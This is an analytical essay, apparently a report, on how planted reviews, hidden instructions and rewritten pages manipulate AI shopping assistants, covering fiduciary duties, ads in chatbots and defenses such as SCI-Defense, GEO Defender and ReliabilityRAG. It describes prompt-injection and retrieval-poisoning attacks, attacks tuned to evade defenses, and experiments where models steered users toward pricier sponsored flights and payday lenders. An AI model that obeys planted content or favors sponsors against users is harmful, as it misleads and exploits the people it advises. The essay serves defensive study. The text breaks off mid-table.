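Hidden text and instructions to an assistant are the easiest kinds of manipulation for outsiders to check for. They can compare a page's code with what visitors see, or read the request inside a button's link, without knowing anything about the firm's motives. False claims are harder to check. An investigator can compare an advertised price with the one at the checkout, but can't establish who is the best plumber in Easterby. Martinez suggests certifying page rewrites that preserve the facts, keep the sources, add no instructions to the model and remain readable. An auditor could check all of this by comparing the page before and after, but couldn't tell from that whether the original was true.

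Payment and feigned agreement don't depend on anyone's state of mind either, but the proof is usually in private contracts, bank statements and account records. An outsider may need a leak or a court order to see them. The Fudan researchers instead posed as clients and paid a vendor $14.

An outsider can partly test whether a passage influences the model without giving the user a reason to choose the product. The test is to remove the passage and see whether the model recommends the product much less often. If it does, somebody still has to judge whether the passage contained a reason to buy. People will sometimes disagree, but they can make that judgment without knowing why the business wrote the passage.

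Only the test of purpose depends entirely on intent, which Google has to infer indirectly. When its staff review a third party's pages on an established site, they consider the design, the quality, the stated authorship and whether copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business publication had copied from a marketplace. It would probably allow a news site's cooking section written by a named freelancer, although both contain links that can earn a commission. The main difference is that someone openly takes responsibility for the cooking section, so the test relies heavily on whether the source is concealed.

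## What an assistant owes the person it advises

A plumber who plants fake reviews deceives the customer who believes them. If an assistant repeats those reviews, the company that runs it also misleads the customer, but the company didn't write the reviews and may not know they are fake. Whether the company has done anything wrong depends on what kind of service an assistant provides.

| An assistant as a | What it owes the customer | How bad it is to repeat a planted review |
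|---|---|---|
| Directory | Correct entries, with the paid ones marked | Not very, because the customer does the choosing |
| Reviewer | An honest judgment of its own, and disclosure of any payment | Serious, because it passes off a stranger's opinion as its own |
| Salesperson | No lies, though it may favor its employer's goods | Not very, because customers expect a sales pitch |
| Professional adviser | Advice that serves the client, after competent checking | Depends on whether it checked with reasonable care |

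The comparison to a directory suits a list of links. It fits badly once a model reads the pages, because the model then takes over the user's job of judging whether a source is trustworthy, as Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) point out in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*. An assistant isn't quite a reviewer either, since it has no first-hand experience of what it recommends. A shop's own chatbot is a salesperson, and customers can see whose goods it sells. People seem to care whether an adviser has a motive to sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a study in which visible signs of a profit motive reduced what people would pay for products an AI recommended.

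An assistant is most like a professional adviser when someone describes their situation and asks what to do. But clients usually pay a professional adviser, who may spend hours on their case, while a free assistant answers in seconds. It would also be unreasonable to expect a financial planner's diligence from an assistant making a suggestion about lunch.

### How far people follow the advice

An adviser's duties matter more if people act on the advice. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults, about 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of one. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, warns against reading these figures as the share of shopping conversations that end in a purchase or in a decision not to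 buy.

Records of what shoppers did next show a smaller effect. *Straight to the Product* (2026) looked at AI answers that named a specific product at a specific store. Within a day, 2.07% of these answers led to a visit to that product's page, compared with 0.02% in an earlier week. Shoppers had brought up only 8% of the products themselves. Few people followed a recommendation within a day, but those who went to the store often went straight to the recommended product. The study was observational, though, and a visit may not lead to a purchase. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) adds that many brand mentions concern something the user already has, such as a Netflix subscription, so counting every later visit to the brand's website would exaggerate the assistant's influence. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, which sells AI-visibility services.

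*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from an AI and could revise their choice. Most (81%) made changes, and 95% of these moved toward the recommendation, on average by about half the distance. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. The advice therefore influenced people's choices without fully determining them, and adding a short explanation made no detectable difference to its influence.

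### Few people notice the promotion

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether an assistant could steer people without their noticing. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used a search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

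| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

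The last column shows what share of the books readers named as promoted really were, on average per reader. Most readers noticed nothing and scored zero, so most of the averages are low. When the chatbot tried to persuade readers without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but four-fifths of the books those readers named were sponsored.

The labels and warning made a difference of 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. Even a 12-point drop would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

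The stakes were low, since most readers took a dollar instead of the book when the researchers offered to swap. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, so the experiment measured how well the chatbot steered readers but not whether this harmed them. And the chatbot was instructed to sell, unlike an assistant that has merely read a planted review. The 61.2% is therefore weak evidence about planted reviews, but the last column suggests that users can't be relied on to protect themselves.

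### The argument for loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in another person's interest. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies have this duty to people who use their AI assistants over a long period.

1. The user relies on the assistant to choose among businesses.
2. The user can't see which businesses the assistant passed over, or why.
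3. The user has shared personal information, which the company could use to help or to exploit them.
4. The company invites this reliance by presenting the assistant as working for the user.
5. Anyone who invites such reliance, from people who can't check the result, must not exploit it for their own benefit or somebody else's.
6. The company must therefore make the assistant's recommendations serve the user.

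The experiments partly support the first premise, since the pension savers gave the advice considerable weight but trusted their own choices more. The second premise holds even when an answer has citations, because they show only the sources the system selected. The third depends on the user. Someone who asks one question about lunch reveals very little, but months of saved conversations may reveal a user's income, health and worries.

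The fourth premise matters most. Lange argues that a fiduciary duty comes from an undertaking to act for another person, and concedes that power over someone's interests isn't enough, because employers have it and are not fiduciaries. A company can make this undertaking through an assistant's design, Lange argues, even if the company's terms of service deny it. Three things strengthen the undertaking: the assistant's purpose, how much the user is invited to disclose, and how long the user is expected to keep using it. On this account, a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months and set it up with their own instructions.

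Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases a similar conclusion on the human-like way chatbots present themselves as advisers. That basis seems too narrow, because a company could escape the duty by giving its assistant a mechanical tone, even if people relied on it just as much.

Legal scholars disagree about the fifth premise. Some regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed on if they had discussed the matter. On that view, a user who knowingly accepts an assistant that earns commissions may have little to complain about.

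If the argument works, a company can be disloyal without doing any harm. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision. An assistant that favored a restaurant because of a commission would be disloyal even if the meal was excellent.

A company is not disloyal when its assistant relies on a planted review, because the company gains nothing from it. If the company has failed in a duty, it is the duty of care, which requires competent judgment and an effort to find out what one needs to know. Lange applies this duty to psychological harms that build up over many conversations. It would apply equally well to a company that could check whether planted reviews mislead its assistant but never does.

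### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The idea is older than AI assistants. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries". According to the abstract of his 2020 essay, reprinted in the blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020), people depend on companies that collect data about them, use it to predict and control what they do, and sell others access to them. He compares these companies with doctors, lawyers and accountants, who owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty.

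Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this would solve much. They argue that directors owe loyalty to stockholders under Delaware corporate law, so a duty to users would divide their loyalty. They also see business models built on pervasive surveillance as a more fundamental problem than the one the proposal addresses. Their broadest worry is that the proposal would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

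*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) replies that accepting these objections would also undermine common methods of regulating other industries, especially financial services. The reply works well against the first objection, because investment advisers owe duties to their clients even when their firms have shareholders, and directors have to obey the law even when doing so reduces profits. It works less well against the objection about business models, which applies more strongly to an assistant funded by advertising than to one funded by subscriptions.

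Lange tries to avoid these objections by making a narrower claim. It covers only assistants that people use over time, and it is meant to supplement competition policy and other regulation. Lange asks companies to change how they make decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves.

Erickson argues that even if an assistant is only a tool, the company can owe the user a duty of loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that human agents betray the people they work for mainly out of self-interest, while evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own is limited, though growing. For now, the more obvious conflict is between the company and the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that secretly gives its agent instructions that conflict with the user's request.

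### What the duties would cost

Loyalty and care are too abstract to guide an answer about restaurants. The table breaks them down into six specific obligations, each of which has a drawback.

| Obligation | What the assistant does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh sources by independence | Gives little extra weight to posts that may share an author | Some honest customers count for less |
| Admit thin evidence | Says when a claim comes only from the seller or from one review | Longer answers, and warnings that people learn to skip |
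| Disclose payment | Says when its operator or a cited source earns money from the recommendation | Less trust, even in accurate answers |
| Show alternatives | Names other options and explains why it ranked them lower | More to read, and more room for planted products |
| Follow the user's criteria | Ranks by what the user asked for, not by what sellers boast about | It may help someone carry out a bad idea |
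| Treat unknown firms fairly | Distinguishes a lack of evidence from signs of fraud | Some invented firms get mentioned |

Disclosing payment can make an assistant seem less neutral and reduce users' trust in it. This happened in an experiment cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), even though users had explicitly asked for the product that carried the advertising disclosure. Wen and colleagues recommend labeling an answer only when there is a clear sign of a commercial tie, such as a link that earns a commission or is marked as sponsored in the page's code. The label would include a note that a commercial tie doesn't make the claim wrong.

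This would avoid most false labels, but it would miss businesses that hide their payments. A blogger who honestly tagged a sponsored link would get a label, while a company that paid for an anonymous Reddit comment would not. An assistant could reduce this unfairness by also saying what it doesn't know, such as who wrote the comment.

Following the user's criteria can conflict with the user's interests. Erickson considers someone who asks for the best vape. A loyal adviser might mention the health risks, but it should still answer, because it is an adviser and not a moral authority. The same restraint makes sense when somebody wants the cheapest flight. The assistant can mention the six-hour layover, but it shouldn't quietly rank flights by comfort.

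An assistant owes loyalty to its user, not to the restaurants of Easterby, so loyalty doesn't directly require it to be fair to unknown firms. Any one user may be safer with an established firm, even if such caution shuts out good newcomers. The case for fairness therefore rests partly on an assistant's influence over a whole market.

### A restaurant for six

Suppose a resident of Easterby asks an assistant for a quiet restaurant for six people on Friday, with good vegan food, at under $40 each. The assistant finds a page where the Copper Pan calls itself the town's best restaurant for groups, and three forum posts from the same week that praise it in similar words. It also finds the menu and a year-old newspaper review of Marlow's, and the website of Saffron Yard, which opened last month.

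A poor answer would be: "The Copper Pan is Easterby's best restaurant for groups. Locals love its food and lively atmosphere, so book early." This presents the restaurant's boast as fact and three posts of unknown origin as the opinion of "locals". It also doesn't address the requests for quiet and for vegan food.

A better answer would be: "I'd suggest Marlow's. It has four vegan main courses at $22 to $28, and the local paper found it quiet last year. Saffron Yard is cheaper and fully vegan, but I found only its own website, so I can't say how noisy it gets. I found several enthusiastic posts about The Copper Pan, but they are recent and very similar, and none mentions vegan food. I couldn't check whether any of the three has a free table on Friday."

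The second answer is more than three times as long, but a user in a hurry can stop after the first sentence. If the posts about the Copper Pan are sincere, the answer is slightly unfair to the restaurant, though it describes the posts without accusing anyone. If the assistant's operator would earn a fee from a booking at Marlow's, the answer should mention that too.

### Orders and evidence in the companies' own rules

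OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions found in web pages have no authority by default, and the model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution directs Claude to treat instructions in search results as information, not as orders, to be skeptical of unreliable websites, and to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people.

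The two documents are similar on these points, and both are more precise about orders than about evidence. Yet in the SearchGEO tests, planted evidence worked, while hidden orders almost always failed. Skepticism toward unreliable websites helps only if the model can recognize them, and a planted review may be on a reputable website.

### Who pays the assistant

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and low-cost Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that it labels each ad and shows it separately from the answer, and that advertisers can't see users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service by October 21, when it reached 89 countries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its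 Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites research that found ads in 10–14% of ChatGPT sessions in which users asked for product recommendations.

Other companies have set different rules for ads. As of May 2026, Google could show ads above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews, while Microsoft kept ads in Copilot separate from the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free.

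Commissions raise a sharper conflict than ads, because the operator earns money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each sale and promised not to favor their products in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout that earned it the fee. OpenAI justified this as a convenience for users. It may well have been, but users couldn't tell whether a merchant ranked higher because its checkout was convenient or because it earned OpenAI a fee.

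Lange says a company should eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, otherwise prevent it from influencing decisions, and stop the activity if neither is possible. OpenAI has taken the second approach with its ads. EconoTimes reports that one system writes the answer while another uses the conversation to search for suitable ads. If this works as described, the separation meets much of the objection, because advertisers can buy space beside the answer but can't pay for a better place in it.

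Outsiders can't easily check that it does. A biased model might also pass ordinary quality tests. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to work ads into its answers lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

The rules can also change. In February OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, but said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A user can then go from an adviser to a salesperson within one app, and the change is easy to miss if both write in the same friendly style.

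OpenAI also chooses ads using the current conversation and, unless the user turns this off, past chats and memories. It reports no effect on its measures of consumer trust but gives no figures in the announcement. Advertisers receive only totals, so this isn't a breach of confidentiality in the usual sense. Someone with a strict view of loyalty would still object that people shared the information to get advice, not to help anyone sell to them.

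Experiments suggest that assistants could steer users toward more expensive products if a company let sponsorship into the answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned commissions from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. The models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and 18 of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

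On average, the models also recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64.1% of the time) than to people who seemed poor (48.6%). The two flights were otherwise comparable, so only the airline and the operator gained from the expensive one, even if overpaying hurts a rich traveler less.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, presumably because the table put the two prices side by side. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant whose operator was sponsored by payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison or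 better-informed users to solve that problem, and they see safety training as the only remedy left.

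## Detecting manipulated sources and answers

An AI company can try to keep planted material out of its recommendations by refusing to use certain sites, screening the pages a search returns, changing how the model weighs them, or checking the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues slipped short promotional comments into what deep-research agents retrieved. They also tested three of these four types of defense and found a serious flaw in each.

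### Refusing to read forums

The simplest defense is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran the agent Co-STORM on their 176 questions. This keeps any comment planted on those sites from reaching the agent. The agent didn't search for replacements for the blocked pages, so it worked from about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5.

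The study's measurements give little support to its conclusion that blocking makes the reports worse. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that these grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, which is plausible. Someone who wants to cancel a Comcast contract may learn more from people who have done it than from official pages, and a report without their advice can still read well. The experiment didn't measure this loss of useful advice.

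A fixed list of blocked sites also misses other sites that accept posts, as well as copies of forum posts elsewhere.

### Text that reads too well

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens a probability *p*ᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A text with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter that drops high-perplexity text can catch some of the meaningless strings that researchers have computed to promote products.

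Zhang and colleagues tested three measures for detecting planted text, all based on how predictable the text was. They used 300 genuine snippets from forums and similar sites, and 300 snippets of the same length that contained planted text. They rated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen planted snippet than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The three measures scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675.

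Even these scores depend on treating *low* perplexity as suspicious, because the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts. An ordinary perplexity filter would remove forum users' informal writing and keep the promotion. Reversing the filter would remove genuine posts that are well written.

Looking for AI-written text is also a poor shortcut for finding manipulation, because a plumber may ask a chatbot to write an accurate page and a fraudster can write a fake review by hand. *SlopShape* (2026) did find that a trained classifier can tell unedited AI-written company blog posts from human ones almost perfectly, at almost no cost.

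An AI company could instead have a language model judge each text the search returns. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only the user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls their three agents make, and checking every page would add 33–61%. They did not calculate how well the checks would work.

### Looking for a sales pitch

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, tested a judge of this kind on product descriptions and web pages. A language model scores each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that run down rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If *a* is the weighted average of the five scores and *m* is the highest of them, the overall score is

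*S* = max(*a*, 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65)) when *m* is at least 0.65, and *S* = *a* otherwise.

The system flags a text when *S* reaches 0.55. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, and a highest score of 0.7 gives an *S* of 0.53 while 0.8 gives 0.59, so one device scored at 0.8 is enough to flag the text. The system moves the flagged item to the bottom of the ranking and records which device was responsible, so the seller can appeal.

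The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 passages from CORE, the optimizer that tests and revises text until a product ranks first. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the passages written as a shopper's reasoning and 96.2% of the invented reviews, and it flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 passages that had lifted a product into the top three. Rewriting every description in neutral language also blocked most manipulation in a smaller test, but it pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

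There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Three of the four researchers also worked on CORE, and the paper's affiliations include TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the defense. CORE's texts are also unusually long, so a simple length limit detected them almost as well as SCI-Defense did. When the researchers shortened the texts to match honest descriptions, the length limit failed, and SCI-Defense at its normal setting stopped few of the shortened texts that still worked. But shortening also weakened the texts, which then put their product in the top three at most 19% of the time, down from 51%.

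The judge is designed not to consider whether a claim is true, which limits what it can catch. It flagged only 2.7% of descriptions with added statistics, which the rewriting model was allowed to make up, and 0.8% of those that listed every conceivable use for the product. Invented numbers will usually pass if the seller states them in neutral prose, and a pushy style may drop an honest seller to the bottom.

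### A reranker that learns to distrust polish

GEO Defender, Li and colleagues' defense against rewritten pages, works in two stages. The first retrains the reranker. The researchers took 12 questions with ten web pages each and rewrote one page per question with each of three GEO methods, which produced 36 training examples. In each example, a small open reranker received the original page, its rewritten version and another relevant, unaltered page. It learned to rank both unaltered pages above the rewritten one.

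To train it, the researchers compared the new reranker with the old one. Let π(*d*) be the probability that a reranker assigns to page *d* as the best of the ten. The change for that page is

*r*(*d*) = log[π_new(*d*) / π_old(*d*)].

For an untouched page *u* and a rewritten page *w*, training minimizes

−log σ(*β*[*r*(*u*) − *r*(*w*)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts. This quantity falls as the new reranker raises *u* relative to *w*. Another term penalizes the reranker for changing the scores of the two untouched pages by different amounts, since their old order presumably reflected how relevant they were. The reranker then passes the best five of the ten pages to the assistant's model.

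The second stage gives that model written guidance. The model first answers the training questions. A language model then compares the good answers with those that cited a rewritten page or dropped too many useful pages, and writes rules from the differences. The rules describe warning signs, signs that a page is trustworthy after all, and when each rule applies. The assistant uses the rules to decide whether to rely on a page, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. The assistant's model needs no retraining, so the method also works with models that a company rents.

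Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender on 88 new questions and seven rewriting methods, with five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It cut the average attack success rate, which counts citations rather than endorsements, from 50.32% to 6.20%. The defended answers cited 94.12% as many untouched pages as answers to the same questions did when nobody had rewritten a page. A fixed warning in the model's instructions lowered the attack success rate only to 46.98%, which fits the modest effect of the defensive prompt in the SearchGEO tests.

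The starting citation rate of 50.32% overstates the effect of the rewriting, because assistants would have cited some of these pages anyway. The ordinary reranker put 56% of the rewritten pages in the top five, compared with the 50% expected from picking five of ten pages at random. The 6.20% citation rate under the defense is therefore probably far below what the same pages would have received without the rewriting. The defense does much more than cancel the advantage of a rewrite, so an honest firm that polishes its page could lose most of its citations.

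### When the optimizers adapt

GEO Defender worked well against all seven rewriting methods, including four that were not used to train it. But none of the seven was designed to evade it, and an optimizer like CORE could also learn from how the defense responds.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested how well an attacker can adapt to a defense. Its planted texts reached the top ten results in 84.6% of cases with no defense, and in 73.2% once the defender added a reranker. Optimizing the attack against a reranker of the same type raised the figure to 79.4%, recovering more than half of the loss, but took almost three times as much computing time. A real seller wouldn't have a copy of the defender's reranker, but could still learn something by publishing variants and watching which ones the assistant cites.

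### Pages that contradict the majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks whether pages agree with one another instead of how they are written. The system first has a model answer the question from each page separately. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those pages to the first model. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one whose pages rank higher in search.

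Suppose ten pages give a restaurant's closing time. Seven list 10 p.m., two list 9 p.m. and one lists midnight. The seven pages that agree on 10 p.m. form the largest consistent set, so the model never receives the other three.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted page getting into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The proof makes several assumptions:

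- At most a fifth of the retrieved pages are planted.
- Planted pages lead to answers that contradict the honest ones.
- The model that checks for contradictions seldom errs, and its errors are independent of one another.

The limits on errors are strict. With 20 pages, four of them planted, one version of the conditions says the checker must report false contradictions between fewer than 1.6% of pairs of honest pages, although it may miss about a quarter of the real contradictions. In simulations with looser limits, the method worked until about a third of the pages were planted.

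The defense also did well in experiments on factual questions. When the top-ranked of ten pages contained an injected instruction, GPT-4o mini answered 49% of one set of questions correctly without the defense and 70% with it. With no planted page, the defense lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It needs an extra model call for every page, which added less than half a second in the researchers' tests with ten pages.

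Recommendations are harder to check because one honest reviewer may prefer Marlow's and another Saffron Yard. If the checker treats different recommendations as contradictions, honest reviews will contradict one another and there may be no majority. If it doesn't, a planted review of the Copper Pan contradicts no other review and passes the check. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, which some questions don't have.

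The study also tested an attack designed to evade the checker. The planted page presented the right answer and a wrong one as alternatives, rather than insisting on the wrong one. When this page ranked first, it got into the chosen set 72.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't suffer, because the model usually chose the right answer. But a seller could still benefit from this attack, because a shortlist that names an unknown rival alongside the market leader is already a good result for the rival.

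| Defense | What it treats as suspicious | What it may miss | Whom it may punish unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Defense | Forceful persuasion | False claims in flat prose | Honest sellers with a pushy style |
| GEO Defender | Resemblance to optimized pages | Rewrites tuned to get past it | Honest firms that polish their pages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Disagreement with most other pages | Planted praise that contradicts nobody, or that forms the majority | A source that is right when most are wrong |

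### Checking the finished answer

A company could also look for signs of manipulation in the answer itself, but manipulated reports didn't stand out in one test of similarity in meaning. Zhang and colleagues compared reports that named a planted business with clean reports on the same question, using a measure on which identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against one another.

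The comparison favors the manipulator, because two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. A stricter test would compare several clean reports on one question. Manipulation would still be hard to detect, because the planted text changes only a sentence or two and the agent writes them in its usual style. Checking whether each recommended business exists might work better against invented firms, but it wouldn't help against a real firm with fake reviews.

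### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that sounds accurate can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 2% of pages are planted, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest pages. Out of 10,000 pages, the result is:

| | Planted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

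Only 180 of the 670 flagged pages, or about 27%, are planted. Honest pages outnumber planted ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest pages can produce more false alarms than there are planted pages. Catching every planted page would raise the share to only 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1.2%, the rate Yu and colleagues reported, would raise it to about 60%.

The perplexity filter that Li and colleagues used for comparison did much worse. It flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages and 252 of 5,544 honest ones, so under 6% of the pages it flagged were rewrites. Flagging pages at random would have been right more often, because 10% of all the pages were rewrites.

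If an assistant wrongly flags a page and quietly relies on another that is just as good, the user loses nothing, but the flagged page's owner loses customers and may never learn why. Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalize small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while a lax one favors whoever can produce the most content. Defenses should therefore be judged on how they affect competition and the diversity of sources as well as on how much manipulation they stop.

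### Following the accounts

An investigator can avoid much of the base-rate problem by starting from a known case of manipulation. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about an invented company from a Chinese GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then collected those accounts' other posts, picked out the names of other clients, and found more accounts by searching for those names.

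Ordinary users rarely write about the same obscure brand from several accounts on the same day. The researchers therefore counted an account as part of the network if it did at least one of three things:

- It promoted several clients.
- It shared a title with another account that promoted the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

They found 3,755 such accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 they analyzed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary goods and services. The accounts on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, had a median of nine followers, so their articles were probably meant more for search engines and assistants than for subscribers. Some accounts worked in pairs across platforms, with one typically repeating the other's title 32 minutes later. A filter that checks one page at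 a time can't detect any of these patterns.

A person checked a sample of the Bilibili accounts without knowing which signs they had shown, and found that 92.3% of those the rule had accepted belonged to the network. The searches made this accuracy easier to reach, because about two-thirds of the active accounts they found met the rule, whereas only one page in 50 was planted in the earlier example. Roughly one accepted account in 13 was a mistake, so a platform should have a person check each account before banning it.

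The researchers then asked nine assistants the questions that the articles were written to answer. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2% if likely copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client is included, though the 20% includes genuine coverage. In a separate set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time. The number of articles the network had published about a client was unrelated to whether an answer named it. The study is strong evidence that assistants cite paid articles, but weaker evidence that the articles change what assistants recommend.

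The network also changed its style. Ranked lists made up 50% of its articles on Bilibili's main accounts in December 2025. After the televised investigation of the invented fitness tracker in March 2026, they fell to 18% by September. One bicycle brand's campaign dropped most of its rankings within days and switched to news stories, buying guides and "corrections" of misleading lists. A filter trained on ranked lists would have missed these new articles. Of the 27 accounts that posted them, 16 had posted rankings for the brand a month earlier, so a list of known accounts would have caught many of them. But only four had posted for the brand before March, so such a list also goes out of date.

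Platforms can do this best because they can also see which accounts share a device or a login. But removing an account doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites, and most of the nine assistants reached the network mainly through those copies.

### One answer proves little

A sudden change in an assistant's recommendations can be a sign of manipulation, but answers also change for no visible reason. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* put 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers. The overlap is low partly because the same phone can appear under slightly different names.

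Auditors therefore have to ask the same question many times. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes a protocol for this, notes that the research literature offers no guidance on how many repetitions are enough. Ordinary statistics gives a rough idea. If an assistant normally names Harlow & Daughter in 20% of its answers, it will name the firm at least four times in ten answers about 12% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%, an auditor needs about 80 answers from before the change and 80 from after, so the auditor has to start collecting answers before anyone suspects a problem. A rise could also come from a new model or a newspaper article, so the auditor still has to check which sources are new and who published them.

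Auditors often save time by questioning assistants through an API, the connection that an AI company offers to software developers. In the shopping study, when the API and the ordinary ChatGPT website received the same question moments apart, their answers shared only 12.0% of the websites they cited. Two answers from the ChatGPT website shared 26.0%, so chance variation explains only part of the difference. Gemini showed a similar gap. An audit through an API may therefore describe answers that ordinary users never receive. This is also a weakness of the work by Tang and colleagues, who reached four of their nine assistants through an API.

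Markers, such as the invented details in the Fudan researchers' articles, give firmer evidence that a particular text influenced an answer. But auditors have to publish false material to use them, and can't detect other people's campaigns this way.

Reports from users and moderators can give investigators a known case to start from. A report should record the exact question, the date, the product and model used, whether the user was logged in, and the cited pages. A screenshot of a strange recommendation is hard to investigate without these details, because the next person to ask may get a different answer.

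### What outsiders can't see

| Evidence | Outside researchers | The site that hosts the post | The AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and their dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
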